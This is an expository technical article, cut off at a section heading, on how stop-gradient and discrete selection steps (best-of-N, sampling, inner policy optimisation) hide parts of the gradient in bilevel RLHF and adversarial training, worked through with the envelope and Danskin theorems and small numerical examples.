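# Differentiating through discrete selection steps when reward models and policies are trained together

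## Selection steps and the part of the gradient they hide

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements about which of its responses are better. The language model, called the policy, produces responses, and a reward model scores them. Developers train both models by computing the gradient of an objective, which is its slope with respect to every parameter, and moving the parameters a small step in the direction that improves the objective.

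Training a reward model and a policy together usually involves a selection step between the two. The program keeps the best-scoring of several responses, draws one response at random, or works with whichever policy is optimal for the current reward. The result depends on parameters that are still in training, but most code treats it as a constant. This doesn't change the gradient for some objectives, but for others it removes part of the gradient, occasionally all of it, and the software gives no warning.

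### The policy, the reward model and the KL penalty

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the basic pipeline in three steps. First, developers train a language model that can follow users' questions. Second, they collect human preference data and fit a reward model to it. Third, they optimise the language model by reinforcement learning. The language model generates responses, the reward model rates them, and the update makes highly rated responses more likely. This pipeline is now one component of post-training, alongside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

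Here x is a prompt and y is a whole response. The policy π is a probability distribution over responses, so π(y | x) is the probability that the model answers x with y. The reward model r_φ(x, y), with parameters φ, returns a single number.

People find it easier to compare two responses than to grade one, so the usual training data are pairs in which a judge chose one response and rejected the other. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, links such choices to scores. It gives the probability that a judge prefers y₁ to y₂ as

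σ(r_φ(x, y₁) − r_φ(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises a response's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. Developers fit φ by maximum likelihood, minimising the average of −log σ(r_φ(x, chosen) − r_φ(x, rejected)) over the pairs.

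The reward model is only a proxy for what people want, so developers do not let the policy maximise it freely. They also penalise the policy for moving away from a reference policy π_ref, the fixed model from which training starts. The objective for a prompt x is

the average of r_φ(x, y) over y drawn from π, minus β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. The number β sets the strength of the penalty.

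This problem has an exact solution, which Lambert derives line by line. Let Z(x) be the sum of π_ref(y | x) · exp(r_φ(x, y)/β) over all possible responses, and define

π_φ(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r_φ(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Dividing by Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. If one solves this definition for r_φ and substitutes the result into the objective, the objective becomes

β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_φ).

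The term β log Z(x) does not depend on π. The other term is never positive and equals zero only when π equals π_φ. So π_φ is the optimal policy, and β log Z(x) is the value it attains. Its probabilities are the reference probabilities, each multiplied by the exponential of reward over β, then rescaled to sum to one.

The formula describes exactly what training aims at, and it is easy to work with when there are few responses. It is not a training method on its own, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible text, which nobody can compute for a language model, and because a real network may be unable to represent π_φ exactly. The analysis in *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (Saxena, Gaur and Aggarwal, 2026) includes an error term for such a gap between the network's policy and π_φ.

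### A two-response example

A simple example has one prompt with two possible responses, A and B. The reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5. The reward model has a single parameter φ and gives A a score of φ and B a score of 0. The true quality of the responses, which the reward model is supposed to track, is 1 for A and 0 for B.

The reference probabilities cancel in the closed-form solution, and the optimal policy picks A with probability

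p(φ) = e^(φ/β) / (e^(φ/β) + 1) = σ(φ/β).

With β = 1, the probability of picking A is 0.5 at φ = 0 and 0.73 at φ = 1. With β = 0.1, the penalty is weaker, so the policy follows the reward more closely and picks A more than 99.99% of the time at φ = 1.

### Upper and lower level

The optimal policy is thus a function of φ, so an objective that uses this policy contains one optimisation problem inside another. Researchers call this arrangement bilevel. The lower level, or inner problem, is to find the best policy for a given reward. The upper level, or outer problem, has an objective that depends on the inner solution. In *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning*, Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) describe an upper-level variable that sets the reward, a policy that adapts to it, and a separate upper-level objective that measures how good the adapted policy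 is. They include reward shaping, contract design and RLHF among the applications.

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *PARL*, wrote RLHF in this bilevel form. Their upper level is the Bradley-Terry likelihood of human comparisons, and the compared responses come from the policy that is optimal for the current reward. Changing φ therefore changes both the policy and the data used to fit φ. They object that the usual pipeline ignores this dependence when it refits the reward model. The objection applies only when the reward model is refitted on responses from a policy it has influenced. If developers collect comparisons once, from a model that the reward has not yet influenced, the data do not depend on φ and the fit has no lower level.

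The optimal policy must also be unique. Zeng and colleagues point out that without regularisation a reward can have many optimal policies. In the example, if β = 0 and φ = 0, every mixture of A and B is optimal, but with any positive β only one policy is. Zeng and colleagues also prove that as the weight on an entropy bonus (a reward for randomness) shrinks to zero, the regularised optimum tends to the most random of the optimal policies. In the example, this limit is the even split between A and B, because the uniform reference makes the KL penalty equivalent to an entropy bonus.

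### Three kinds of selection step

A selection step, or selector, is any operation that picks one item out of many. Alignment training uses three sorts.

A hard argmax returns the highest-scoring candidate from a finite list. Best-of-N applies it to N responses generated by the policy, keeping the one a scorer ranks highest. In the example, a hard argmax on the rewards returns A if φ > 0 and B if φ < 0.

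A random draw samples an item from a distribution. Every response a language model generates in training is a random draw, and so is every preference pair developers build from those responses. In the example, the draw returns A with probability σ(φ/β).

Solving an inner optimisation is the least obvious case of selection, because the candidates are whole policies and the computation may take days of training. It selects the best policy for the given reward from all the policies that the network could represent.

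### Direct and indirect terms

All three selectors lead to the same piece of calculus. Let w(φ) be the selection and let g(w, φ) be an objective that uses it. The parameter φ can appear in g explicitly, and it also acts through w. Blondel and Roulet (2024), in *The Elements of Differentiable Programming*, apply the chain rule to this composition:

total derivative = ∂g/∂φ with w held fixed + (∂g/∂w) · (dw/dφ).

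The direct term is the part of the gradient with w held fixed, and the indirect term is the part that comes from the selection changing. In a bilevel problem, their sum is the hypergradient. Blondel and Roulet call dw/dφ the only problematic factor, since there is usually no explicit formula for w. Zeng and colleagues write the same sum in terms of a reward parameter and an optimal policy. Saxena and colleagues use different symbols for the full and partial derivatives with respect to the reward parameter, which helps prevent the typical mistake of confusing the two.

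For random draws the selection that varies with φ is the distribution. If p_φ(y) is the probability of drawing y, the derivative of the average of g(y, φ) is

Σ p_φ(y) · ∂g(y, φ)/∂φ + Σ g(y, φ) · dp_φ(y)/dφ,

with both sums over all responses. The left sum is the direct term and the right sum the indirect one. The gradient that Chakraborty and colleagues derive for RLHF has both. They rewrite the indirect sum with the score function, the gradient of the log-probability of the sampled item, which turns it into an average over samples.

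When the policy is the closed-form optimum, the score function for a single response is 1/β times the difference between the reward gradient for that response and the average reward gradient under the policy. Because of the factor 1/β, a weakly penalised policy reacts strongly to changes in the reward wherever it still spreads probability over several responses. The hypergradient of Saxena and colleagues has the same form, with a direct term plus an indirect term divided by a temperature, which plays the role of β in their setting.

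Stop-gradient is an instruction to automatic differentiation, the software that computes gradients from program code, to treat a quantity as a constant. It keeps the value of w but replaces dw/dφ with zero, so only the direct term of the gradient remains. Developers sometimes write the instruction explicitly. More often the structure of the program has the same effect, because the selected response passes to the next stage as stored text with no record of how it depended on φ. *EvoLM* (2026), for example, trains a policy together with a model that writes the criteria for scoring it. The policy takes K update steps while the criteria-writer stays fixed, and then the criteria-writer takes K steps on preference pairs from the policy's outputs, so each phase treats the other model's output as a constant.

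How much the missing term matters depends on the objective, and the two-response example includes both extremes. With β = 1 and φ = 0, the policy picks A with probability p = 0.5.

One candidate objective is the optimal penalised value, the highest score any policy can reach after subtracting the KL penalty. For a policy that picks A with probability p, the penalised score is pφ minus the penalty. Its direct slope in φ is p, which is 0.5 here. The indirect term is the score's slope in p multiplied by dp/dφ = 0.25. The policy already maximises this score, so the slope in p is zero and the indirect term vanishes (the envelope theorem gives the general conditions for this). For example, raising φ to 0.1 with p held at 0.5 raises the score from 0 to 0.05. If the policy also adapts, the score rises to 0.05125. The extra 0.00125 shrinks with the square of the step, so it does not affect the slope.

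The other candidate is the expected true quality of the response. A is worth 1 and B is worth 0, so this equals p(φ). The reward parameter φ affects it only through the policy, so the direct term is zero. The entire slope, p(1 − p)/β = 0.25, comes from the policy's response to the reward. Increasing φ to 0.1 raises expected quality from 0.5 to about 0.525.

| Objective, at φ = 0 and β = 1 | Value | Direct term | Indirect term | Full slope |
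|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal penalised value | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Expected true quality | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Applying stop-gradient to the policy gives the exact gradient for the penalised value. For true quality it gives zero, so φ never moves, although raising it would improve the responses. Recovering the missing 0.25 requires dp/dφ, which takes one line of algebra here but implicit differentiation, or an approximation to it, for a trained network.

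### Why the software does not complain

As β approaches zero, the curve σ(φ/β) approaches a step and the policy becomes a hard argmax, flat on both sides of a jump at φ = 0. The slope at φ = 0 is 0.25/β, which is 2.5 when β = 0.1 and grows without limit as β shrinks. At φ = 1, the slope is already below 0.0005 when β = 0.1.

Blondel and Roulet note that the derivative of a hard argmax is zero almost everywhere and undefined at ties. *Learning with Differentiable Perturbed Optimizers* (2020) makes the same observation for a wide class of discrete operations, including ranking. For a single choice among fixed candidates, zero is the correct derivative, because if A leads by a clear margin, a tiny change in its score doesn't change the choice.

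The difficulty begins when the objective averages over many such choices. Suppose the program adds random noise to each of the two rewards and returns the response with the higher noisy score. Blondel and Roulet prove that if the noise comes from a Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve from the statistics of extreme values) with scale β, the program returns A with probability σ(φ/β). The optimal policy in the example chooses A with the same probability, so sampling from that policy is equivalent to taking a hard argmax over noisy scores. *Automatic Differentiation of Programs with Discrete Randomness* (2022) treats a coin flip similarly, as a hard threshold on p − U, where p is the probability of heads and U is a uniform random number between 0 and 1.

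If we run the noisy comparison 1,000 times with β = 1, then repeat it with the same noise after raising φ from 0 to 0.1, the winner stays the same in about 975 runs. In the other 25 or so, the noise had left B barely ahead, and A now wins. Each of those runs gains a full point of quality, so the average rises by about 0.025, a slope of 0.25. Halving the increase in φ halves the number of runs that flip, but each flip still adds a full point, so the slope of the average stays near 0.25 however small the increase. The derivative within each run is still zero, so averaging the derivatives across runs gives 0 instead of the 0.25 slope of the average quality.

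Averaging a function's derivatives under noise often gives the same result as differentiating its average. Blondel and Roulet contrast the step function with the rectified linear unit, max(u, 0), which is common in neural networks. The rectified linear unit has a kink but no jump, and averaging its derivatives gives the correct slope. Averaging the step function's derivatives gives zero instead of the correct slope.

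Variation in candidates and prompts can also smooth the average, without deliberately added noise. If the score gaps between candidates spread over a continuous range, a small change in the scorer flips a small share of the choices. Random candidates alone do not guarantee a smooth average. If best-of-two draws its candidates from the reference policy in the example, it returns A with probability 0.75 for every positive φ and 0.25 for every negative φ, because there is only one gap size and every choice between different responses flips when φ changes sign. A language model has so many possible responses, over so many prompts, that the steps are tiny and the average is smooth for practical purposes.

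Automatic differentiation follows the operations carried out in one run of the program. The calculations on the chosen branch are ordinary differentiable arithmetic, and the software differentiates them correctly. For the selection itself, it records either a derivative of zero, which is correct for that run, or nothing, because the selector returned an integer index. The derivative fails to exist only at exact ties, which are rare. The software therefore reports no error, even though it returns the derivative of a single run and the developer wanted the derivative of an average over runs.

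*ADEV* (Lew, Huot and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the resulting gradient points the wrong way. A program flips a coin that lands heads with probability θ. Heads gives a loss of 0 and tails a loss of −θ/2, so raising θ lowers the loss from tails but makes tails rarer. The expected loss is (θ² − θ)/2, which is lowest at θ = 0.5. Ordinary automatic differentiation includes only the change in the loss from tails, a slope that averages −(1 − θ)/2. This is negative for every θ between 0 and 1, so gradient descent keeps raising θ past the optimum and towards 1, where the coin never lands tails and the expected loss is back to 0. Adding the missing indirect term, θ/2, gives the correct slope, θ − 1/2.

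In *GradInf*, Arya, Huot and colleagues (2026) list discrete randomness and random control flow among the constructs that make standard automatic differentiation fail, and they say that no single replacement works well in every setting. A developer can test for a missing term by changing φ slightly, rerunning the whole process including the selection, and comparing average outcomes. Arya and colleagues show that if the two sets of runs use independent randomness, the variance of the estimated slope grows without bound as the change in φ shrinks. In the two-response example, with a change of 0.1, estimating the slope of 0.25 to within a standard error of 0.05 takes about 20,000 draws at each setting. Reusing the same noise at both settings reduces that to just under 1,000.

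## The envelope theorem and Danskin's theorem, condition by condition

The derivative of the optimal penalised value in the two-response example has no indirect term, because the policy already maximises the value being differentiated. Economists call the general result the envelope theorem. Danskin's theorem, from optimisation theory, also covers maxima with several solutions. Under both theorems, a program can treat a selection as a constant and still get the exact gradient if the upper and lower levels share an objective, the selection is an exact and unique maximiser, and the set of allowed selections stays fixed.

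### The two theorems

Let S be the set of allowed selections and let g(a, φ) be the objective, where a is a selection from S. The value function is the best attainable result,

V(φ) = max over a in S of g(a, φ),

and a*(φ) is a selection that attains it. According to the envelope theorem, wherever V has a slope, that slope is ∂g/∂φ with a held fixed at a*(φ). The direct term is the whole gradient.

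When a is a number and a* changes smoothly with φ, the indirect term is (∂g/∂a) · (da*/dφ). At a maximum in the interior of S, ∂g/∂a is zero, so the term vanishes however quickly a* changes. For example, let g(a, φ) = φa − a²/2, where a can be any real number. Setting ∂g/∂a = φ − a to zero gives a* = φ, so V(φ) = φ²/2, which has slope φ. Differentiating g with respect to φ while holding a fixed gives a, which equals φ at the maximum.

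A different argument does not use the derivative of a*. If we hold fixed the selection that is best at φ and change φ by a small amount h, that selection is still allowed, so V(φ + h) is at least g(a*(φ), φ + h), with equality at h = 0. The curve V therefore lies on or above the curve for the fixed selection and touches it at φ. If both curves have a slope there, the slopes must be equal, or the curves would cross. The theorem gets its name because V is the upper envelope of the curves for all the selections. The argument works whether the selection is a number, a response or a whole policy.

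In *Convex-Concave Min-Max Stackelberg Games*, Goktas and Greenwald (2021) credit Afriat (1971) with first using Lagrange multipliers to differentiate a value function, and Milgrom and Segal (2002) with reaching his conclusion under weaker assumptions.

The touching argument takes for granted that V has a slope. Danskin's theorem, which dates from 1966, gives conditions for this. In the version that Cevher (2023), in *Mathematics of Data*, teaches, S must be compact, which for sets of numbers or vectors means closed and bounded. Any finite set qualifies. The objective g must be continuous, and its gradient in φ must exist for every selection and vary continuously. Then V has a slope in every direction d:

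slope of V in direction d = max over all maximisers a of d · ∇g(a, φ),

where ∇g is the gradient in φ with a held fixed and the dot stands for the inner product. If there is only one maximiser, V is differentiable and its gradient is ∇g(a*, φ). *Interpreting Robust Optimization via Adversarial Influence Functions* (2020) includes a further conclusion, that V is locally Lipschitz, meaning that its rate of change stays bounded near any point. V can therefore have kinks but no jumps, even where the selection itself jumps.

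None of these conditions involves a derivative with respect to a, so the theorem applies to selection steps that have no useful derivative.

### The same objective at both levels

In the quadratic example, suppose the developer wants a* to be close to 1 and so maximises −(a* − 1)². The inner problem still sets a* = φ, so the full slope is −2(φ − 1). But φ does not appear in −(a − 1)² once a is fixed, so the direct term is zero, and training using only this term leaves φ where it started.

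Smaller mismatches between the two levels' objectives also make the direct term differ from the full slope. If the upper level keeps the φa part of the objective but omits −a²/2, its value is φ² and its full slope is 2φ, twice the direct term a* = φ. The direct term also falls short when a developer differentiates the raw reward of an optimised policy and omits the KL penalty used in the optimisation. In the two-response example with φ = 1 and β = 1, the raw reward has a direct slope of 0.73 and a full slope of 0.93.

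The inner and outer problems may optimise in opposite directions, provided they share the same objective. In adversarial training, the inner problem finds the small change to an image that raises a classifier's loss the most, and the outer problem adjusts the classifier to lower that worst-case loss. The gradient of V is the same whether the developer wants to raise or lower V. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, describe the standard method as solving the inner maximisation and then differentiating the loss at the solution. They add that Danskin's theorem does not strictly apply, since practical solvers do not find the exact maximum.

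### An inexact maximiser

Suppose the inner solver returns a = φ + e instead of φ. Substituting this into φa − a²/2 gives φ²/2 − e²/2, so the error lowers the value by e²/2. The direct term is a, so it is off by e. With φ = 1 and e = 0.1, the value is 0.495 instead of 0.5, which is 1% too low, while the gradient is 1.1 instead of 1, which is 10% too high. To reduce the gradient error to 1%, the solver would have to get within 0.01% of the optimal value.

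A flat training curve is therefore weak evidence that the gradient is accurate, and a small KL penalty makes it weaker. In the two-response example at φ = 0, the optimal policy picks A half the time. A policy that picks A 60% of the time loses 0.02 in penalised value when β = 1 and only 0.002 when β = 0.1. The error in the direct term is 0.1 in both cases.

This square-root relationship holds beyond the quadratic example. If g has a downward curvature of at least μ in a, and ∂g/∂φ changes by at most L per unit change in a, then the gradient error for a value gap of δ is at most L√(2δ/μ). The quadratic example has μ = L = 1 and reaches this bound.

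*Towards a constructive framework for control theory* (Osinenko, 2025) claims a much better rate. It restates Danskin's theorem for approximate optimisers, because a computer working to finite precision generally cannot find exact ones, and it bounds the error in the slope by the value gap δ itself. The quadratic example contradicts this bound, because the gap is e²/2 and the error is e, which is larger than the gap for every positive e below 2. The second half of the proof is wrong because it derives an inequality for selections whose value gap shrinks to zero along with the step in φ, then applies it to every selection with a gap of up to δ. The first half holds, so the slope of V in a given direction is at most the largest slope among the near-optimal selections.

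Goktas and Greenwald also obtain a gradient error proportional to the value gap, but they assume in addition that any change in the selection changes the objective at least in proportion. A smooth interior maximum violates this assumption because the objective is flat there, but a maximum at a boundary can satisfy it. For example, if a may not exceed 1 and φ = 2, the quadratic objective is still rising at a = 1. Choosing a = 1 − e instead lowers the objective by e + e²/2, so a small value gap implies a small gradient error.

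Another remedy is to differentiate through the solver's steps instead of treating its output as a constant. Suppose the solver starts at a = 0 and each step takes it halfway to φ. With φ = 1, the results are as follows.

| Steps | a | Value gap | Gradient error, a held fixed | Gradient error, differentiating through the steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.008 | 0.125 | 0.016 |
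| 5 | 0.969 | 0.0005 | 0.031 | 0.001 |

The error in the last column is the square of the error beside it. Before the solver converges, the objective still has a slope of φ − a in a. Adding this slope times da/dφ, the derivative of the solver's output, supplies most of the missing gradient. The remaining error is (φ − a)(1 − da/dφ), a product of two errors that both shrink as the solver runs. The method has to store or recompute every inner step, and it depends on da/dφ being roughly correct. If the solver starts from a stored earlier solution and takes a single step, da/dφ is only 0.5, so half of the original error remains.

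All these rates assume that the solver is close to the true maximum. It may instead stop at another stationary point, where the slope in a is zero but the value is far from the maximum. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives an example with a one-layer network, max(θx, 0), a squared loss and a single data point with input 0 and target 0. Let θ = 1 and let the adversary move the input anywhere between −1 and 1. The worst input is x = 1, where the loss is 1 and its slope in θ is 2. The point x = 0 is stationary, and the loss and its slope in θ are both zero there. A solver that stops at x = 0 therefore gives the outer problem a gradient of zero, and training stalls.

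Cevher reports results on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, that suggest how much the quality of the inner search matters. One classifier was trained against the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single large step, and another against ten smaller steps of projected gradient descent (PGD), which moves the image to raise the loss and pulls it back whenever it leaves the allowed range. Cevher then tested both against the ten-step attack. The classifier trained on the single-step attack scored 42.6% at its best and 1.5% by the end of training, while the one trained on the ten-step attack fell from 46.7% at its best to 39.9% by the end.

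The first classifier still scored 94% against the single-step attack at the end, probably because training had shaped it so that one step no longer found the damaging perturbations. If so, the inner solver's errors were systematic, and the outer optimization exploited them. The comparison does not isolate the gradient error from other effects of training on weak attacks, but it gives a reason not to assume that solver errors average out.

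### Ties between maximisers

Suppose a reward model with two parameters gives one response the score φ₁ and another the score −2φ₁ + φ₂. At φ = (0, 0), both scores are zero, and their gradients are (1, 0) and (−2, 1). The developer wants to lower the higher of the two scores, perhaps because both responses are bad and the model overrates them.

A step of 0.1 against the gradient (1, 0) moves φ to (−0.1, 0), which lowers the first score to −0.1 but raises the second to 0.2. A step of 0.1 against the other gradient moves φ to (0.2, −0.1), which lowers the second score to −0.5 but raises the first to 0.2. Both steps raise the maximum from 0 to 0.2, and a smaller step raises it proportionally less.

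Moving φ to (−0.1, −0.3) lowers both scores to −0.1. Danskin's formula can be used to find such a direction. The slope of the maximum is the largest of the tied candidates' slopes, so a direction that lowers the maximum must lower all the tied scores. The steepest such direction is opposite to the shortest weighted average of the tied gradients, which here is (0.1, 0.3), with weights of 0.7 and 0.3.

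Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) claim in an appendix corollary to *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that the gradient at any one inner maximiser, if nonzero, gives a descent direction for the worst-case loss. Their proof uses Danskin's formula to show that the slope of the maximum in the direction of that gradient is at least the gradient's squared length, which is positive. They then wrongly conclude that a step in the opposite direction must lower the maximum.

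That conclusion would follow for a differentiable function, where reversing direction reverses the sign of the slope. At a tie, slopes are one-sided and the maximum can rise in both directions. Cevher's counterexample is the maximum of xδ over δ between −1 and 1, which equals |x|. At x = 0 every δ is a maximiser, and choosing δ = 1 gives a gradient of 1, but a step in either direction raises |x| because x = 0 is already its minimum. The example with two scores is worse because a descent direction exists, but the negative of either gradient is not one.

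Latorre, Krawczuk, Dadi and colleagues (2023) published the correction in *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training*, showing that updating with the gradient at an optimal adversarial example can increase the worst-case loss whatever the learning rate. They proposed a replacement, Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), which computes many maximisers and combines them to find a direction that lowers the maximum. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) later adapted the method to text models.

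Latorre and colleagues compared DDi with ordinary PGD training on a synthetic problem and on CIFAR-10. Cevher, a co-author, shows a CIFAR-10 comparison that ran for 200 epochs (passes through the training data) on ResNet18, an 18-layer image network. In networks with smooth activation functions and no batch normalisation, which rescales activations using statistics of the current batch, DDi was more stable and increased robustness faster early in training. In networks with rectified linear units and batch normalisation, PGD training still performed better. Latorre and colleagues write that current theory cannot explain this. Cevher concludes that the lack of a guaranteed descent direction doesn't seem to matter in practice.

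The mathematical question is settled, but the correction's practical gain is narrow. DDi helped in the networks that meet Danskin's smoothness conditions. Rectified linear units violate these conditions because they are not differentiable at zero.

In the seminar talk *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, Cevher reports that searches from different starting points end at clearly different perturbations of the same image, with similarly high losses. These are near-ties rather than exact ties. When a near-tie has a unique winner, a small enough step against the winner's gradient lowers the maximum, so the near-tie only limits the learning rate. In the two-score example at φ = (0.01, 0), the scores are 0.01 and −0.02. Any step shorter than 0.015 against (1, 0) lowers the maximum, but a step of 0.1 raises it to 0.18. At an exact tie, there may be no learning rate that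 lowers the maximum.

Averaging over a batch of images also helps, because a step that raises the worst-case loss on one image may lower it on the others. Madry and colleagues make a weaker claim that still holds after the correction, which is that a small enough step lowers the loss on the particular adversarial example the solver found.

If g is convex in φ for every selection, the gradient at one maximiser is a subgradient of V, the slope of a plane that touches V and never rises above it. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) relies on this property after rewriting its problem in a convex form. A step against a subgradient may raise V, but for any point where V is lower, a short enough step brings φ closer to it. In the two-score example, the step to (−0.1, 0) raises the maximum but reduces the distance to the better point (−0.1, −0.3) from 0.32 to 0.30. Repeated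 steps of shrinking size therefore still make progress, but slowly. In Goktas and Greenwald's analysis, a subgradient method takes on the order of 1/ε² steps to get within ε of the optimum. The worst-case loss of a neural network is not convex in its parameters, so adversarial training has no such guarantee.

Ties are also harmless when the inner and outer problems both minimize or both maximize the same objective. *A Tale of Evil Twins* (2019) considers an attacker who alters both an input and the model's parameters to lower the same loss. For a minimum, Danskin's formula takes the smallest slope among the tied selections instead of the largest. A step against the gradient of any tied selection lowers that selection's loss, and the new minimum is no higher than that loss. By the same reasoning, a developer who wants to raise the highest of several scores can follow the gradient of any tied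 winner. Ties can cause problems when the outer problem tries to lower a maximum or raise a minimum.

### A feasible set that depends on the parameters

Goktas and Greenwald work through a problem in which φ changes the allowed selections as well as the objective. The outer variable x lies between −1 and 1, and the outer problem is to minimise

V(x) = max of x² + y + 1, over y between −1 and 1 with x + y ≤ 0.

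The objective increases with y, so the inner solution is at the upper limit, y* = −x. Substituting this gives V(x) = x² − x + 1, with slope 2x − 1. The minimum is 3/4, at x = 1/2. Holding y fixed and differentiating instead gives 2x, which is zero at x = 0, where V is 1.

With a step size of 1, descent along the fixed-selection gradient replaces x by −x, so the iterates alternate between two points whose average is 0, not the correct answer of 1/2. Descent along the true gradient replaces x by 1 − x. Starting from 1/8, it alternates between 1/8 and 7/8, which average to 1/2. Smaller steps would stop the oscillation in both cases, but descent along the fixed-selection gradient would converge to 0.

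Both levels here have the same objective, and the maximiser is exact and unique. The indirect term is nonzero because the limit on y changes with x. At the limit, the objective still has a slope of 1 in y, and raising x lowers y* at a rate of 1, so the indirect term contributes the missing −1. If the limit were fixed, y* would not change and the indirect term would be zero.

The general envelope formula handles this with Lagrange multipliers. If the constraint has the form c(y, x) ≥ 0, its multiplier λ measures how much the best value would rise for each unit by which the constraint loosens. The gradient of V is then

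∂g/∂x + λ · ∂c/∂x, with y and λ held fixed.

In the example c = −x − y and λ = 1, so the formula gives 2x − 1. The formula doesn't require differentiating the inner solution, and Goktas and Greenwald point out that most solvers for convex problems return the multipliers along with the solution. Their theorem assumes that V is convex, that the objective and constraints are concave in the inner variable, and that for every x some selection strictly satisfies all the constraints. V may still have kinks, where the theorem gives the full set of subgradients.

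The same distinction applies to constraints on a policy. A developer might maximise reward while keeping the KL divergence from the reference policy below a fixed number. The set of allowed policies then does not depend on the reward parameter φ, so the direct term is the full gradient. But if the developer looks for the policy closest to the reference policy among those that reach a target average reward, the set of allowed policies does depend on φ.

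In the two-response example, let φ = 1 and the target be 0.75. The closest policy that meets the target picks A with probability 0.75, at a divergence of 0.13. Raising φ makes the target easier to reach, so the divergence falls at a rate of 0.82 per unit of φ. The formula for the divergence does not contain φ, so the direct term is zero. The multiplier on the reward constraint is log 3, about 1.10. Multiplying it by 0.75, the slope of the average reward in φ, gives the rate of 0.82.

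### The highest score among N fixed responses

Suppose a program has N stored responses to a prompt x and computes the highest score that the reward model gives to any of them:

M(φ) = max over i = 1, …, N of r_φ(x, yᵢ).

A finite set of responses is compact, the score is the objective at both levels, and a program can find the exact maximum by checking every response. If the scores vary smoothly with φ, then by Danskin's theorem the gradient of M is the gradient of the top response's score. Automatic differentiation returns the same gradient when it differentiates that score and treats the selection as fixed.

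In the two-response example, the highest score is max(φ, 0). Its slope is 1 when A wins and 0 when B wins. At φ = 0 the two responses tie, and the slope is 1 to the right and 0 to the left. Software has to return a single number there, usually the gradient of whichever response comes first in the list, or an average of the tied gradients. Ties between duplicate responses are harmless because their scores have the same gradient, so any choice between them is correct.

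M has kinks at other ties but no jumps, so averaging its derivatives over many prompts gives the slope of the average, as it does for the rectified linear unit. The winner's true quality jumps when the winner changes, because the scorer selects the response by one measure and the developer judges it by another. Averaging the derivatives of true quality therefore does not give the slope of its average.

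## Reward learning where the policy's response cancels

The envelope theorem allows a program to hold the policy fixed when the upper level differentiates the same value that the policy maximises. Three training methods meet this condition, although two of them need some algebra to show it. The first learns a reward from examples of good responses. The second fits a reward to human comparisons while pushing the policy's best attainable value up or down. The third fine-tunes a policy on its own responses that pass a check.

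### A reward learned from demonstrations

A demonstration is a prompt together with an expert's response to it. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain such responses. In *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022) choose the reward parameters φ by maximum likelihood, so that the optimal policy for that reward gives the demonstrations the highest probability. Their policies maximise reward plus an entropy bonus. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) set out the version for language models, which replaces the entropy bonus with a KL penalty.

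This objective looks like a bad candidate for stop-gradient. The reward parameters affect log π_φ(y | x) only through the policy, so the direct term is zero, as it was for expected true quality in the two-response example. But taking the logarithm of the closed-form optimal policy gives

log π_φ(y | x) = log π_ref(y | x) + (r_φ(x, y) − V_φ(x))/β,

where V_φ(x) = β log Z(x) is the optimal penalised value. The reference term does not depend on φ, and r_φ depends on it explicitly. V_φ is a maximum over policies of the same penalised reward that π_φ maximises, so its gradient is the average reward gradient over responses from π_φ, with the policy held fixed. The gradient of the log-likelihood is therefore

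(1/β) · (∇r_φ(x, y) − average of ∇r_φ(x, y′) over y′ drawn from π_φ).

Averaged over the data, this is the mean reward gradient over the demonstrations minus the mean reward gradient under the policy. The two forms of the objective have the same value and the same total derivative at every φ, but applying stop-gradient to the policy gives zero for one form and the exact gradient for the other.

Suppose that experts choose A in 80% of demonstrations in the two-response example, with β = 1. The reward gradient is 1 for A and 0 for B, so the slope of the log-likelihood is 0.8 − p(φ). The slope is 0.3 at φ = 0 and reaches zero at φ = log 4 ≈ 1.39, where the policy also picks A 80% of the time. A program can estimate this slope using only demonstrations, samples from the policy and the gradient of the reward model, without differentiating the policy.

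Zeng, Garcia and colleagues prove that when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, this problem is the dual of maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which finds the most random policy whose average features match those of the demonstrations. The gradient of the reward with respect to the weights is then the feature vector, so the averages match wherever the gradient of the likelihood is zero. The likelihood is also concave in the weights, so any such point is a global optimum.

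The cancellation requires the policy to be the exact optimum for the current reward, with the same β and reference policy as in the formula. It also requires the closed form, which holds only if the policy family contains π_φ. If the family doesn't contain π_φ, the envelope theorem still gives the gradient of the best value within the family, but the reward minus that value is no longer β times a log-probability ratio. "Demonstration average minus policy average" is then the exact gradient of a different objective.

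*From Data to Rewards* (Benechehab, Singer and colleagues, 2025) studies a two-level problem. The inner level trains a model within a fixed family to maximise a reward for resembling the true outputs, and the outer level chooses the reward by likelihood. Solving this problem generally requires implicit differentiation. But when the data and the model are both Gaussian and the reward is quadratic, both levels have closed-form solutions, and the best reward penalises errors in inverse proportion to the noise in the data.

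### Demonstrations and preferences together

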